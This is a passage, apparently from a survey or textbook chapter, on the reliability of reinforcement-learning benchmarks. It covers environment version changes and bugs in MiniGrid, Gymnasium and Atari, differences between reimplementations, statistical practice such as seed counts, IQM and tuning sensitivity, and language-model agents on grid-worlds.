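Three years later, the same researchers and a colleague reached a much less favourable conclusion in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025). They built a library called Pharos, in which an agent can play the same MDP with different observations. One version shows a simple image, and the other gives a vector of numbers that fully describes the state.

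The experiments used four families of environments. Simple grids and frozen lakes had fewer than 100 states, while versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout had millions. Within each family, the variants differed in features such as grid size or number of cars. DQN was trained on every variant with both kinds of observation, using five seeds, for 50,000 steps in the small environments and 600,000 in the large ones.

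They then fitted linear models to predict DQN's total regret from the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the effective horizon, which reflects how far ahead an agent has to look. The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in regret it accounts for.

| Results included in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All results | 0.09 |
| Image observations only | 0.3 |
| Vector observations only | 0.6 |
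| Simple grids only | 0.42 |
| Freeway only | 0.67 |
| Breakout only | 0.92 |
| Frozen lakes only | 0.96 |

The overall model is almost useless, even though it also includes the family and the type of observation. Part of the reason may be that it has a single adjustment for images, which can't represent an effect that changes direction between environments. DQN had more regret with images than with vectors in the simple grids, but less in Freeway and Breakout.

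However, this doesn't explain the poor fit for images alone. In Freeway, the type of observation was the only significant predictor, so the formal measures contributed little to the model's fairly good fit. The high values for Breakout and the frozen lakes are also less impressive than they look, because each model only had to fit variants of one environment, and the researchers did not test it on new ones.

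The study therefore supports using the formal measures to compare variants of one environment when the observations stay the same, but not to rank different environments by difficulty for deep agents. Conserva and colleagues mostly studied DQN, but PPO's performance correlated with DQN's at 0.81, so the pattern is probably not specific to DQN.

Small environments weren't always easy for DQN. A tabular agent did better than DQN on the small grids, though DQN did better in Breakout, where the tabular agent didn't succeed within the time limit. DQN never found the best policy for the frozen lake when it had to learn from images. A Deep Sea grid of size 20 could also be much harder if the agent has to learn from a picture of it.

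### From small environments to Atari

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) repeated the Rainbow Atari study on a small scale to test whether findings from small tasks hold for large ones.

Rainbow combines DQN with six improvements from earlier papers. The original study tested it on 57 Atari games. At five days per run and five runs per game, that comes to about 34,200 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. Obando-Ceron and Castro used two smaller suites to test the effect of adding each improvement to DQN and removing each one from Rainbow. The first suite was four classic control tasks, such as CartPole, where an agent trains in under two hours on an ordinary processor. The second was MinAtar, a set of five Atari games redrawn on 10-by-10 grids.

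As on Atari, combining all the improvements gave the best overall agent. *Distributional* learning, in which the agent predicts the whole range of possible returns and not only the average, helped on Atari. In the small tasks, however, adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, for example in Acrobot and MinAtar's Freeway. In the classic control tasks, it helped only in combination with another improvement (Castro, 2021, *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research*).

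Researchers who tested only on small tasks could also have rejected a good idea. Munchausen learning, added to a distributional version of DQN, had set a new record on Atari, but in the classic control tasks and MinAtar it brought little or no improvement over the same agent without it. Results also differed between the two small suites. Replacing Rainbow's distributional method with a newer one made the agent worse in classic control but usually better in MinAtar.

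Obando-Ceron and Castro already knew the Atari results when they made these comparisons. A better test is to discover something on small tasks and then try it on large ones, which they did once. DQN normally uses the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, an error measure that gives less weight to large errors. On all nine small tasks, training with the Adam optimiser and the ordinary squared error worked much better. They then compared the two combinations on 60 Atari games, with five runs each, and the new one was clearly better overall.

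This is good evidence that a finding can carry over from small tasks to Atari, although it is a single success. The finding also depended on the optimizer. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to beat the squared error, so a researcher who switched to the squared error without also changing the optimizer would probably have made DQN worse on Atari.

Small tasks also need so little compute that researchers can repeat them many times. Obando-Ceron and Castro ran each classic control task a hundred times because the results from ten runs were too uncertain to interpret. Few groups have enough compute to do that on Atari, where some published differences between algorithms may be just as uncertain.

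More recent studies test whether findings carry over between tasks, but not from small tasks to large ones. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model helped evolve learning algorithms on one simulated walking task at a time, and the researchers retested four of them on other walking tasks. The algorithm evolved on Humanoid, the robot with the most joints, improved performance on seven of eight other tasks. Each of the four came from a different task, so it is impossible to tell whether Humanoid is a good task for developing algorithms or produced a good one by chance.

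*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms that learn from expert recordings changed with the source of the recordings, which could be a person, a hand-written script, a planning program or another trained agent. Rankings from different sources agreed less than rankings from random groups of datasets of the same size. The data source can therefore change the ranking even when task size is not a factor.

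## Versions, reimplementations and default settings

Two papers that report scores on MiniGrid-DoorKey-6x6-v0 can have used grids of different sizes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for MiniGrid, this environment's grid was only 5 by 5 tiles until March 2023, when the developers corrected it to 6 by 6. Inside its outer wall, the smaller grid has two rooms of three tiles each. The agent and the key take up two of the three tiles in the first room, so the agent has almost nothing to search. In the larger grid, one room has four tiles and the other has eight.

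The step limit probably changed too. If it is ten times the square of the grid's width, as in the 8-by-8 room, it rose from 250 to 360. A 20-step solution would then have scored 0.928 before the correction and 0.950 after it, and a 28-step solution in the larger room would still score slightly more than 0.928. A higher score after March 2023 could therefore come from a better agent or just from the new limit.

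The release notes don't give a start date for the error. An August 2022 release that replaced separate classes for some environments with arguments may have introduced it. If so, only results from the seven months after that release would be from the wrong size, and older results would be from the correct one.

### Version suffixes

The version number at the end of an environment's name is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. Brockman and colleagues promised to raise the number whenever a Gym environment changed, so that CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1. Gymnasium identifies an environment by a namespace, a name and a version, as in ALE/Pong-v5, and Towers and colleagues describe raising the number after any change in behaviour as a convention. In Jumanji, a registered name such as Snake-v1 stands for a particular configuration, and Bonnet and colleagues raise the number when they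 make "significant changes".

Jumanji's rule leaves the most to the developers' judgement, because they must decide whether a correction is significant. Even a strict rule works only if the developers notice that behaviour has changed and remember to raise the version number.

MiniGrid's March 2023 release followed this convention. In the ObstructedMaze environments, balls block some of the doors. The level generator sometimes placed a ball on top of an existing box, which left the agent unable to open certain doors or finish the task. The developers made several of these environments always solvable and registered the fixed versions as v1. If 5% of the old levels were unsolvable, a perfect agent would succeed on 95% of v0 levels and 100% of v1 levels. The Farama Foundation doesn't give the real percentage, so converting old scores into new ones requires running the old generator.

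The same release corrected DoorKey and Go To Object, but the notes list no new suffix for either. The Go To Object error was in detecting whether the agent was next to its target, so it affected the test for success.

Jumanji's developers have also corrected several errors that could affect scores. A copy of the project's release notes on Ecosyste.ms lists fixes for an incorrect action mask in the number puzzle 2048, a mix-up of rows and columns in Maze's mask, and a wrong condition for reaching the goal in RobotWarehouse. The notes don't record whether the suffixes changed.

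A wrong mask can hide legal moves or mark illegal ones as legal. If the Maze code swapped the two coordinates, an agent in row 2, column 5 would have received the mask for row 5, column 2. The mask would have been guaranteed to be right only where the row and column numbers were equal. The error would also have affected Jumanji's masked random baseline, so the correction could have changed both the agent's score and the baseline's.

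A higher number doesn't always mean that old scores are useless, however. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* explain the following changes:

| Change | Reason | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-v3 to v4 (April 2026) | The optional rain did not behave as documented | None for agents tested without rain |
| LunarLander-v2 to v3 (October 2024) | Resets left part of the old world in place, and the optional wind was not random in each episode | Runs with the same seed could differ; the wind matters only if the researcher turns it on |
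| CarRacing-v2 to v3 (October 2024) | Completing the track now counts as termination and no longer as truncation | The same drive earns the same return, but many algorithms learn from a different target |

CarRacing-v2 treats reaching the finish as a truncation, so an algorithm that bootstraps at truncations would add the estimated value of driving on. CarRacing-v3 treats it as a termination, so the same algorithm adds nothing. A trained agent's score is therefore comparable across the two versions, but a learning algorithm's score may not be.

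Developers seldom publish scores from before and after a correction. Gymnasium's simulated robots are a partial exception. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that some robots used to get a bonus for being "healthy", which roughly means upright, even on steps when they were not. Restricting the bonus to healthy steps made learning faster, so an algorithm tested on v5 may appear to learn faster than one tested on v4 just because the bonus changed. Version 5 also corrected a contact-force penalty that had always been zero and a robot whose left foot had about twice the friction of its right. Researchers had already used these environments in hundreds of papers by then.

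### Changes that leave the name alone

The suffix doesn't cover changes to the software around the environment, such as wrappers. Until February 2023, a bug in MiniGrid's ViewSizeWrapper left the size of the agent's window unchanged. During that time, a researcher who compared a 3-by-3 window with the default one might have trained both agents on the same view and concluded that window size made no difference. The developers also changed SymbolicObsWrapper twice within five months, first to include the agent's position and then to correct mismatched coordinates.

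The software underneath the environment can change too. In Gymnasium's Pusher task, a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Error fixes in version 3 of MuJoCo, the simulator the task runs on, revealed that the object in Pusher-v4 was lighter than air. The same environment code therefore produced a different physical task depending on which version of MuJoCo was installed. The Farama Foundation has since blocked Pusher-v4 from running with the newer version and corrected the object in Pusher-v5.

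SMAC has the same risk because its battles run in StarCraft II, a commercial game. A battle's name, such as 3s5z, identifies the units but not the version of the game. If a game update makes one type of unit stronger, the battle changes even if SMAC's code doesn't. Win rates should therefore be reported with the game's version number.

One name can cover several tasks even when the software is the same. In the Farama Foundation's Hopper-v3 and Hopper-v4, users can set the weights of the reward terms, the amount of randomness at reset, and whether the episode ends when the robot falls, but none of these settings appears in the name.

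The same suffix can also mean different code in different libraries. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, follows versions 4 and 5 of Gymnasium's robots, but according to its *Mujoco (gym)* page, it also accepts older names, such as Ant-v3, as aliases. A package's version number is more precise, but two numbers can refer to the same code. MiniGrid 2.5.0 and 3.0.0 are identical because the developers uploaded the same code twice by mistake.

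### Losing a life in Atari games

Default settings cause a similar problem, because researchers may not realize they have made a choice. Castro compared the defaults of several libraries for Atari games. The libraries agree on most settings, including random no-ops at the start and reward clipping. But in games with several lives, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end a training episode whenever the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium wait until the game is over.

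Suppose the agent is about to lose a life and would collect another 100 points with its remaining lives. If the episode continues after the loss, the learning target for this step includes nearly all of those points, so losing the life seems to matter little. If the episode ends there, the target includes none of them, and the agent learns to avoid losing a life as if it were losing the whole game. This can make the agent more careful, but it can also stop it from sacrificing a life to score more points.

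Ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life can also change what a reported return means. An agent that collects 100 points on each of three lives scores 300 per game but only 100 per training episode. Researchers who use this setting should therefore report the score for the full game.

Castro trained DQN both ways, with five seeds each, and found that the setting can greatly affect performance. Two DQN scores from different libraries may therefore differ even if both researchers kept the default settings. The learning curves cover only DQN, so they don't show how large the effect would be for other algorithms.

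CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 also press the fire button automatically in games that need it to start. In the other two libraries, the agent has to discover that it must press the button.

Defaults also change over time. The Atari emulator now uses sticky actions by default, whereas the early DQN results came from games without them. It now allows 108,000 frames per episode, or half an hour of play, while the first Atari experiments stopped after five minutes. An agent that can survive indefinitely therefore has six times as long to collect points.

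### Fast copies of older suites

Many researchers now use versions of older suites rewritten to run on graphics processors. Besides NAVIX, examples include Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter, and the version of MinAtar in the gymnax library. The rewrites make much longer experiments practical, but their scores are comparable with older ones only if the rules are the same.

Some differences between reimplementations and originals are deliberate, such as NAVIX's flat reward for success. Others are easier to overlook, such as rlevo's treatment of a timeout as a termination. A copy can also become outdated when the original changes. EnvPool has its own version of MiniGrid's MultiRoom-N4-S5-v0, which the Farama Foundation fixed in May 2026. If EnvPool's copy is older than that fix, the two environments now differ but share a name, including the version suffix.

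Comparing images is not enough to check that a copy of an environment is equivalent to the original. For its simulated robots, EnvPool publishes pictures of the first frame next to the same frame from Gymnasium. These can reveal a wrong starting position or a missing object, but not a wrong reward, transition or time limit.

In a stricter test, the tester puts both programs in the same state, gives them the same action, and compares the next state, the reward and the two end signals, then repeats this for many states and actions. The tester usually has to copy the state from one program to the other, because the programs may have different random number generators and build different levels from the same seed. In a grid-world as small as the key-and-door room, the tester can check every state.

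This still leaves the level generators, which the tester can compare only statistically. If a fault makes 1% of levels unsolvable, a sample of 20 levels will miss it 82% of the time. A sample needs about 300 levels to have a 95% chance of including an unsolvable one.

Running a trained agent in both programs is a useful final check, but it needs many episodes. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 95% to 93% requires about 2,200 episodes in each program. Equal scores show only that this agent is not sensitive to any remaining differences. For example, an agent that never goes near lava would score the same in a copy where the lava was harmless.

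### Two robots called Hopper

The clearest measurement of how much such differences matter comes from outside grid-worlds. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, each include a Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Both use the MuJoCo simulator. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one Hopper also do well on the other.

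Gym's Hopper has three joints, while DeepMind's has four. Gym's reward combines a bonus for staying healthy, a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for large forces, whereas DeepMind's reward is between 0 and 1 at each step. In Gym, the episode ends when the robot falls. In DeepMind's version, an episode always lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot that has fallen receives no reward unless it gets up again.

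Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms with 30 seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the environment will do next. The researchers added a version of Gym's Hopper in which the episode continues after a fall, to find out whether early termination explained the results.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, no early termination | DeepMind Control |
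|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | about as good as before | struggles |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about as good as before | earns no reward |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | earns no reward |

Whether learning a model helps or harms an agent depends on the benchmark version and the algorithm. A researcher who used only Gym would conclude that it does no harm and may help, while one who used only DeepMind's version would conclude that it ruins the agent's performance. However, Voelcker and colleagues note that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

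Early termination may explain MBPO's failure, but not ALM's. The other possible causes are the extra joint and the different reward, whose effects the experiment doesn't separate. The algorithms' settings could also be part of the problem. All the algorithms were first published with results on Gym's Hopper, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the original settings. They tried moderate tuning on DeepMind's version without success, though a more thorough search might have found settings that work.

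They also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that gets no reward from the environment. It is designed to learn skills that a second network can identify from the robot's behavior. In the original study, which used Gym's Hopper, the robot learned various ways of moving. In DeepMind's version of Hopper, the robot mostly moved into a fixed pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

The likely reason is that different poses are easy to tell apart, and without early termination nothing stops the robot from holding one on the ground for the rest of the episode. With early termination, a robot that falls over loses the rest of its episode. This comparison is weaker than the first, because Voelcker and colleagues used their own implementation of DIAYN and compared its behaviour with published videos. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that some of DIAYN's apparent skill came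 from the environment's early-termination rule.

Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, and few of them care about this particular robot. The difference in results between the two robots therefore matters, even if their different joints and rewards make the difference unsurprising. If an algorithm's success doesn't carry over to another one-legged robot with nearly the same goal, it is poor evidence about legged robots in general.

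### What a paper should report

Castro recommends that researchers publish their code, the versions of their libraries and a full list of hyperparameters, which are the settings of the learning algorithm. They should also describe how the environment corresponds to the formal model. For an experiment with MiniGrid's 8-by-8 key-and-door room, the description could look like this:

| Setting | Example |
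|---|---|
| Environment and suffix | MiniGrid-DoorKey-8x8-v0 |
| Package versions | minigrid 3.1.0, gymnasium 1.3.0 |
| Arguments changed from their defaults | none |
| Wrappers, in order | ImgObsWrapper only |
| Actions | all seven, with no action mask |
| Reward in training | MiniGrid's formula, no shaping or clipping, γ = 0.99 |
| Reported results | success rate and average length of successful episodes |
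| End of an episode | at the goal or after 640 steps; the algorithm bootstraps at the limit |
| Starting levels | level seeds 0 to 999 for training, 10,000 to 10,999 for testing |
| Amount of training | 10 million agent steps |
| Learning algorithm | all hyperparameters, and the exact version of the code |

Some suites need further entries. For Atari games, these include the frame skip, the probability of sticky actions, the number of no-ops, the time limit and what happens when the player loses a life. For simulated robots, they include the version of the physics engine, and for Jumanji puzzles, the generator and the instance size.

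A reported amount of training needs a unit, because Atari benchmarks count it in either frames or agent steps. With a frame skip of four, the usual 200 million frames are 50 million agent steps, while the 100,000 agent steps of the Atari 100k benchmark are 400,000 frames.

Researchers should also keep a copy of the software, because old versions can become hard to run. In June 2025, Gymnasium's developers moved versions 2 and 3 of the simulated robots to a separate package because they depend on an unmaintained library. Anyone rerunning an experiment on Hopper-v2 now has to install that library as well.

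## Training runs, tuning and the choice of tasks

Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms, A and B, on the key-and-door room five times each, using a different training seed each time. The only reward is at the goal, so a run tends either to solve the task or to learn nothing. A solves it in all five runs and B in three. If every successful run finds the shortest solution, A's average return is 0.96 and B's is 0.57. But none of B's runs scored close to 0.57, and its median run did as well as A's.

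### How many runs would settle it

Two of the ten runs failed. If the algorithms were equally good, each of the 45 possible pairs of runs would be equally likely to be the two that failed. Both runs belong to B in 10 of those pairs and to A in another 10, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven with a probability of 20/45, or 0.44. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

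More runs would help, as the table shows. The last column assumes that A always succeeds and B succeeds 60% of the time.

| Runs of each algorithm | p-value if A always succeeds and B succeeds in exactly 60% of runs | Chance that the experiment gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.087 | 37% |
| 15 | 0.017 | 78% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 95% |

Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which here takes 16 runs of each algorithm. But that number depends on the true success rates, which the researcher doesn't know. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and five in five with a rate as low as 48%. If B's true rate were 90%, the experiment would need 78 runs of each algorithm.

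Runs of the same algorithm differ mainly because each agent's network starts with different random weights and each agent learns from its own stream of experience (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*). Early luck can have lasting effects, because what an agent has learned determines what it sees next. Even in a simple maze where every agent could learn a nearly optimal policy, 30 agents trained with the same algorithm varied widely.

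In 2017 many researchers still reported five runs or fewer. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the training seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a split with a p-value this low is easier to find than the value itself would imply. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example in which two algorithms that perform equally well appeared to differ when each was run with five seeds (p = 0.031).

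### The interquartile mean

A suite adds the problem of combining scores from many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this on Atari 100k, a benchmark where agents learn each of 26 games from only 100,000 steps. They ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported.

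Researchers usually summarised results with the median human-normalised score across games, but it was so variable that they would need 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate it precisely. The mean can be dominated by one game with an enormous score. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 20, the mean is 3.0, mostly because of the last run, while the IQM is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.6.

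The IQM suits Atari better than all-or-nothing grid-worlds. If an algorithm solves a room in 15 of 20 runs, the IQM discards all five failures, and the algorithm scores the same as one that never fails. Across a suite of 16 such rooms, an algorithm could fail every run in four of them and still get a perfect IQM. The success rate on each task is more informative for these suites.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval with every summary score, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. This method draws a new sample of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method can't represent outcomes that never occurred in the original runs. Algorithm A succeeded in all five of its runs, so every new sample also has five successes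 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

This analysis changed the results of several published comparisons. The reported medians had placed the algorithm OTR above DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for short training, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but only because its developers had scored it differently. Most researchers report performance at the end of training, whereas CURL's score used the best evaluation during training. If an agent's true score stays at 50 and each evaluation has random error with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten evaluations will average about 65. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

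For several claimed improvements on Procgen, the estimated probability that the newer algorithm beats the older one on a randomly chosen game was only 50–70%. For the claimed improvement of UCB-DrAC over PLR, it was 40–50%.

### Current practice

IQMs with bootstrap intervals are now common in Atari papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses them because a few unusually successful runs can inflate the mean. The number of runs has changed less. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports all three summaries with intervals, but uses three seeds for each of 56 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs.

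The choice of summary still affects the ranking in that paper. IMPALA-Macro has a higher mean than plain IMPALA (18.0 against 16.6) but a lower interquartile mean (2.7 against 3.2). The paper's own method leads on all three measures, so its main result doesn't depend on the choice.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises running several seeds and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence." It adds that reproducibility doesn't require identical runs. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with another seed.

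### Unequal tuning

By one count, DQN has 16 hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and Rainbow has 25. Researchers often tune their own algorithm carefully but run the older one with its published settings, and this difference in tuning alone can determine which scores higher.

"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" introduced the Atari 100k benchmark in 2019 and reported that its algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. But Rainbow's settings came from experiments with 500 times as much training. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for the shorter test, mainly by making it learn more often and from longer sequences of rewards. The tuned version, DER, beat SimPLe.

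Tuning can also make an algorithm look better by luck. Suppose the researcher in the first example tried 20 settings of algorithm A, with five runs each, and reported only the best. Even if every setting had a true success rate of 60%, the same as B's, there would be an 80% chance that at least one succeeded in all five runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend using one round of runs to select the settings and a second to compare the algorithms. The second round should use new seeds, so that lucky runs from the first don't count in the comparison.

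A fair comparison also depends on how much tuning users will do. In this invented example, A has two possible settings, and B performs equally well with any setting.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first setting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A, second setting | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, any setting | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A researcher who tunes A separately for each task gets an average of 0.85, so A wins. With a single setting for both tasks, A gets 0.6 and loses. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's *sensitivity* as the difference between these two numbers:

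sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting

A's sensitivity is 0.25 and B's is 0. Adkins and colleagues measured sensitivity for PPO and several variants that rescale some of the numbers it learns from. They tested 625 combinations of four hyperparameters on five simulated robots, in more than 4.3 million runs. No variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Three variants performed better than plain PPO by rescaling its estimates of how good each action is, but all three were more sensitive, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than performance. The ranking of plain PPO and one of these two variants depended on how many hyperparameters the researchers tuned for each robot.

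Adkins and colleagues suggest that some of the progress that papers report may therefore come from algorithms that gain more from tuning. The experiment covers only one family of algorithms and five fairly similar tasks. Leaving out any one task changed the exact values but mostly preserved the pattern.

### Training length

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether hyperparameter settings that work well for short training also work for long training. The study varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and a version of DQN on 26 games, with five seeds each, about 108,000 runs in total.

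The best settings mostly carried over from one algorithm to the other, but they mostly did not carry over from the 400,000 frames of Atari 100k to 40 million frames. For DER, even the ranking of values for Adam's ε changed, although researchers usually treat this small constant in the optimiser as a numerical safeguard. The best settings also differed between games, and the ranking of batch sizes in Kangaroo was roughly the reverse of that in Gopher.

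Castro cites this study as evidence that training length can change the ranking of algorithms. The study ranks different settings of the same algorithm, so it supports that claim only indirectly. If each algorithm needs new settings at a new training length, a comparison that keeps the old settings may favour whichever algorithm they suit. Rainbow's loss to SimPLe is more direct evidence.

Comparisons between agents also depend on whether training is measured in episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, while another reaches the goal by chance after 100. By the second episode, the first agent may already have a nearly optimal policy. On a graph that counts episodes, it seems to learn much faster, although it has had about 100 times as much experience. This affects suites such as bsuite, which usually fixes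 the number of episodes. Patterson and colleagues prefer to fix the number of steps when measuring how well an agent uses its experience.

### Which games to include

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games used in research, with five seeds per game. The ranking of the two algorithms and the size of the gap between them depended heavily on the subset. Bootstrap intervals don't measure this variation, because the bootstrap resamples the runs within each game and keeps the list of games fixed.

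Suppose one algorithm is better on 34 of 57 games and a second is better on the other 23. The second algorithm will be better on most games in 32% of random five-game subsets. A researcher who chooses the games after seeing the results can make either algorithm win.

The subsets of Atari games used for testing vary widely. The first DQN paper used seven games, and the paper that introduced A3C used five of those. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) uses sets of 20, 26 and 60 games for different experiments. The 26-game set is justified because it is the standard one for Atari 100k, but scores from the three sets aren't directly comparable.

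Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for a small subset of games that could stand in for the full suite. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and used each possible set of five games to predict an algorithm's median score on all 57. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.

| Games used | Variance in median scores explained (R²) | Typical error |
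|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10% |
| Atari-10 | 0.992 | 7% |
| The seven games from the first DQN paper | 0.756 | 39% |

One well-chosen game predicts the median score better than the seven games used for DQN, but a 10% error can still reverse a close comparison. When Aitchison and colleagues applied Atari-5 to a paper outside their data, the estimates were off by 19% on average, and two of the four algorithms swapped ranks. C51 had a true median of 109 and IQN had 129, but Atari-5 estimated them at 96 and 95. The error was similar for all four algorithms, and that paper's main conclusion would not have changed.

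Aitchison and colleagues also provide separate validation games, so researchers can tune on one set and test on another. The original Atari benchmark had a similar split, but Castro notes that many researchers now tune and test on the same games.

### How many abilities 57 games test

If five games nearly determine the median, the other 52 add little information about it. Scores on ten games can explain 80% of the variation in scores across the whole suite. Some of the overlap is obvious, since the two most strongly correlated games, Alien and Ms. Pacman, have almost the same rules. The suite therefore tests far fewer than 57 independent abilities, at least judging by results from existing algorithms.

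Ten predictive games don't show how many abilities the games require. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, though they are different things. Atari algorithms likewise differ in how recent they are and how long they trained, and the largest training runs grew more than a thousandfold in five years. Newer algorithms with more training may do better on most games, whatever abilities those games require. A study of algorithms with equal training would give better evidence about how many abilities the games share.

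The correlations can also fail to reflect abilities that few algorithms have. Atari-5 predicts scores poorly on the games that are hardest to explore, where many algorithms do no better than random play. Solving those games would be an important advance, but it might hardly change an algorithm's Atari-5 score. More generally, Aitchison and colleagues prove that two algorithms that differ only on a game outside the subset must get the same score on the subset. They therefore recommend testing the exploration games separately.

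The designer of a grid-world suite can add redundant tasks without noticing. MiniGrid's four sizes of the key-and-door task count as four environments but test much the same skills. If a suite has ten navigation rooms and one memory task, memory has a weight of one eleventh in the average score. Castro recommends relying less on averages and looking at which games improve and what they have in common.

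### The cost of a reliable ranking

In *Position* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues question whether researchers can do enough runs to rank algorithms reliably. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small environments, including grid-worlds, and treated the results as ground truth. They then simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment.

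Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more unless it performs best in every environment. Agarwal and colleagues had found the intervals adequate from about ten runs, but they used a different standard. They checked the interval for one algorithm on 26 games, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. The number of runs needed also depended on how Jordan and colleagues weighted the environments, and for one weighting, ten were enough. Even valid intervals can be too wide to distinguish the algorithms.

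The compute needed for 100 runs depends on the environment. At five GPU-days per run, 100 runs on each of 57 Atari games would take about 78 GPU-years for one algorithm. In MDP Playground, where a DQN run takes 35 seconds, 1,000 runs take less than ten hours on a laptop core.

Jordan and colleagues' second objection is that a ranking shows which algorithm did better but not why. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. Of these, 131 compared performance on benchmarks, but only 51 included an experiment designed to understand how an algorithm works.

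Their example of such an experiment uses a grid-world with four rooms and two goals. One goal is 10 steps from the start and worth 5, and the other is 17 steps away and worth 10. They asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in the places it visits often. Because the grid is small, they could compute the optimal value of every state and measure how far each agent was from optimal.

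Methods that sometimes restart the agent in rarely visited states improved the policy over more of the grid. No method came close to the optimal values everywhere, but the return from the starting tile alone would not have shown this. Another experiment varied the size of a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. With a small bonus, the agent tended to settle for the nearer goal. With a very large one, it practically ignored both goals until the bonus wore off. Testing only one bonus size might have shown only that the method worked or failed.

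These experiments can't replace shared benchmarks, because each research group designs its own around a particular question. If one group studies restarts in four rooms and another studies bonuses in a maze, a reader can't tell which method is more useful. A common suite lets readers compare results from different groups, provided the versions, training lengths and tuning also match. Castro adds that reviewers can judge results more easily on a benchmark they know well.

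Jordan and colleagues accept that benchmarks are still useful for checking whether an idea works outside a controlled experiment. They want researchers to make weaker claims based on benchmark results and to report failures as well as successes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing the score of every run, so that later researchers can apply a different summary, pick another subset of games or add their own runs.

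## Language-model agents on grid-worlds

The agents described so far all trained in the environment they were tested in, or in a close variant of it. Researchers now also use grid-worlds to test large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and often images. These models usually play without any training on the task. Their scores depend partly on what they learned beforehand and partly on the software that connects them to the environment.

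### One turn of play

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a program called the harness calls *step* for it. In the key-and-door room, the harness would reset the environment, turn the observation into text and send it to the model with a short instruction. The model might reply with some reasoning and the words "turn right". The harness would then carry out that action and send the next observation.

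The model's weights do not change between turns, so a model that has seen the key can use that fact on the next turn only if the harness includes it in the next request. The harness therefore carries information from one turn to the next, as a recurrent network does in an ordinary agent with memory.

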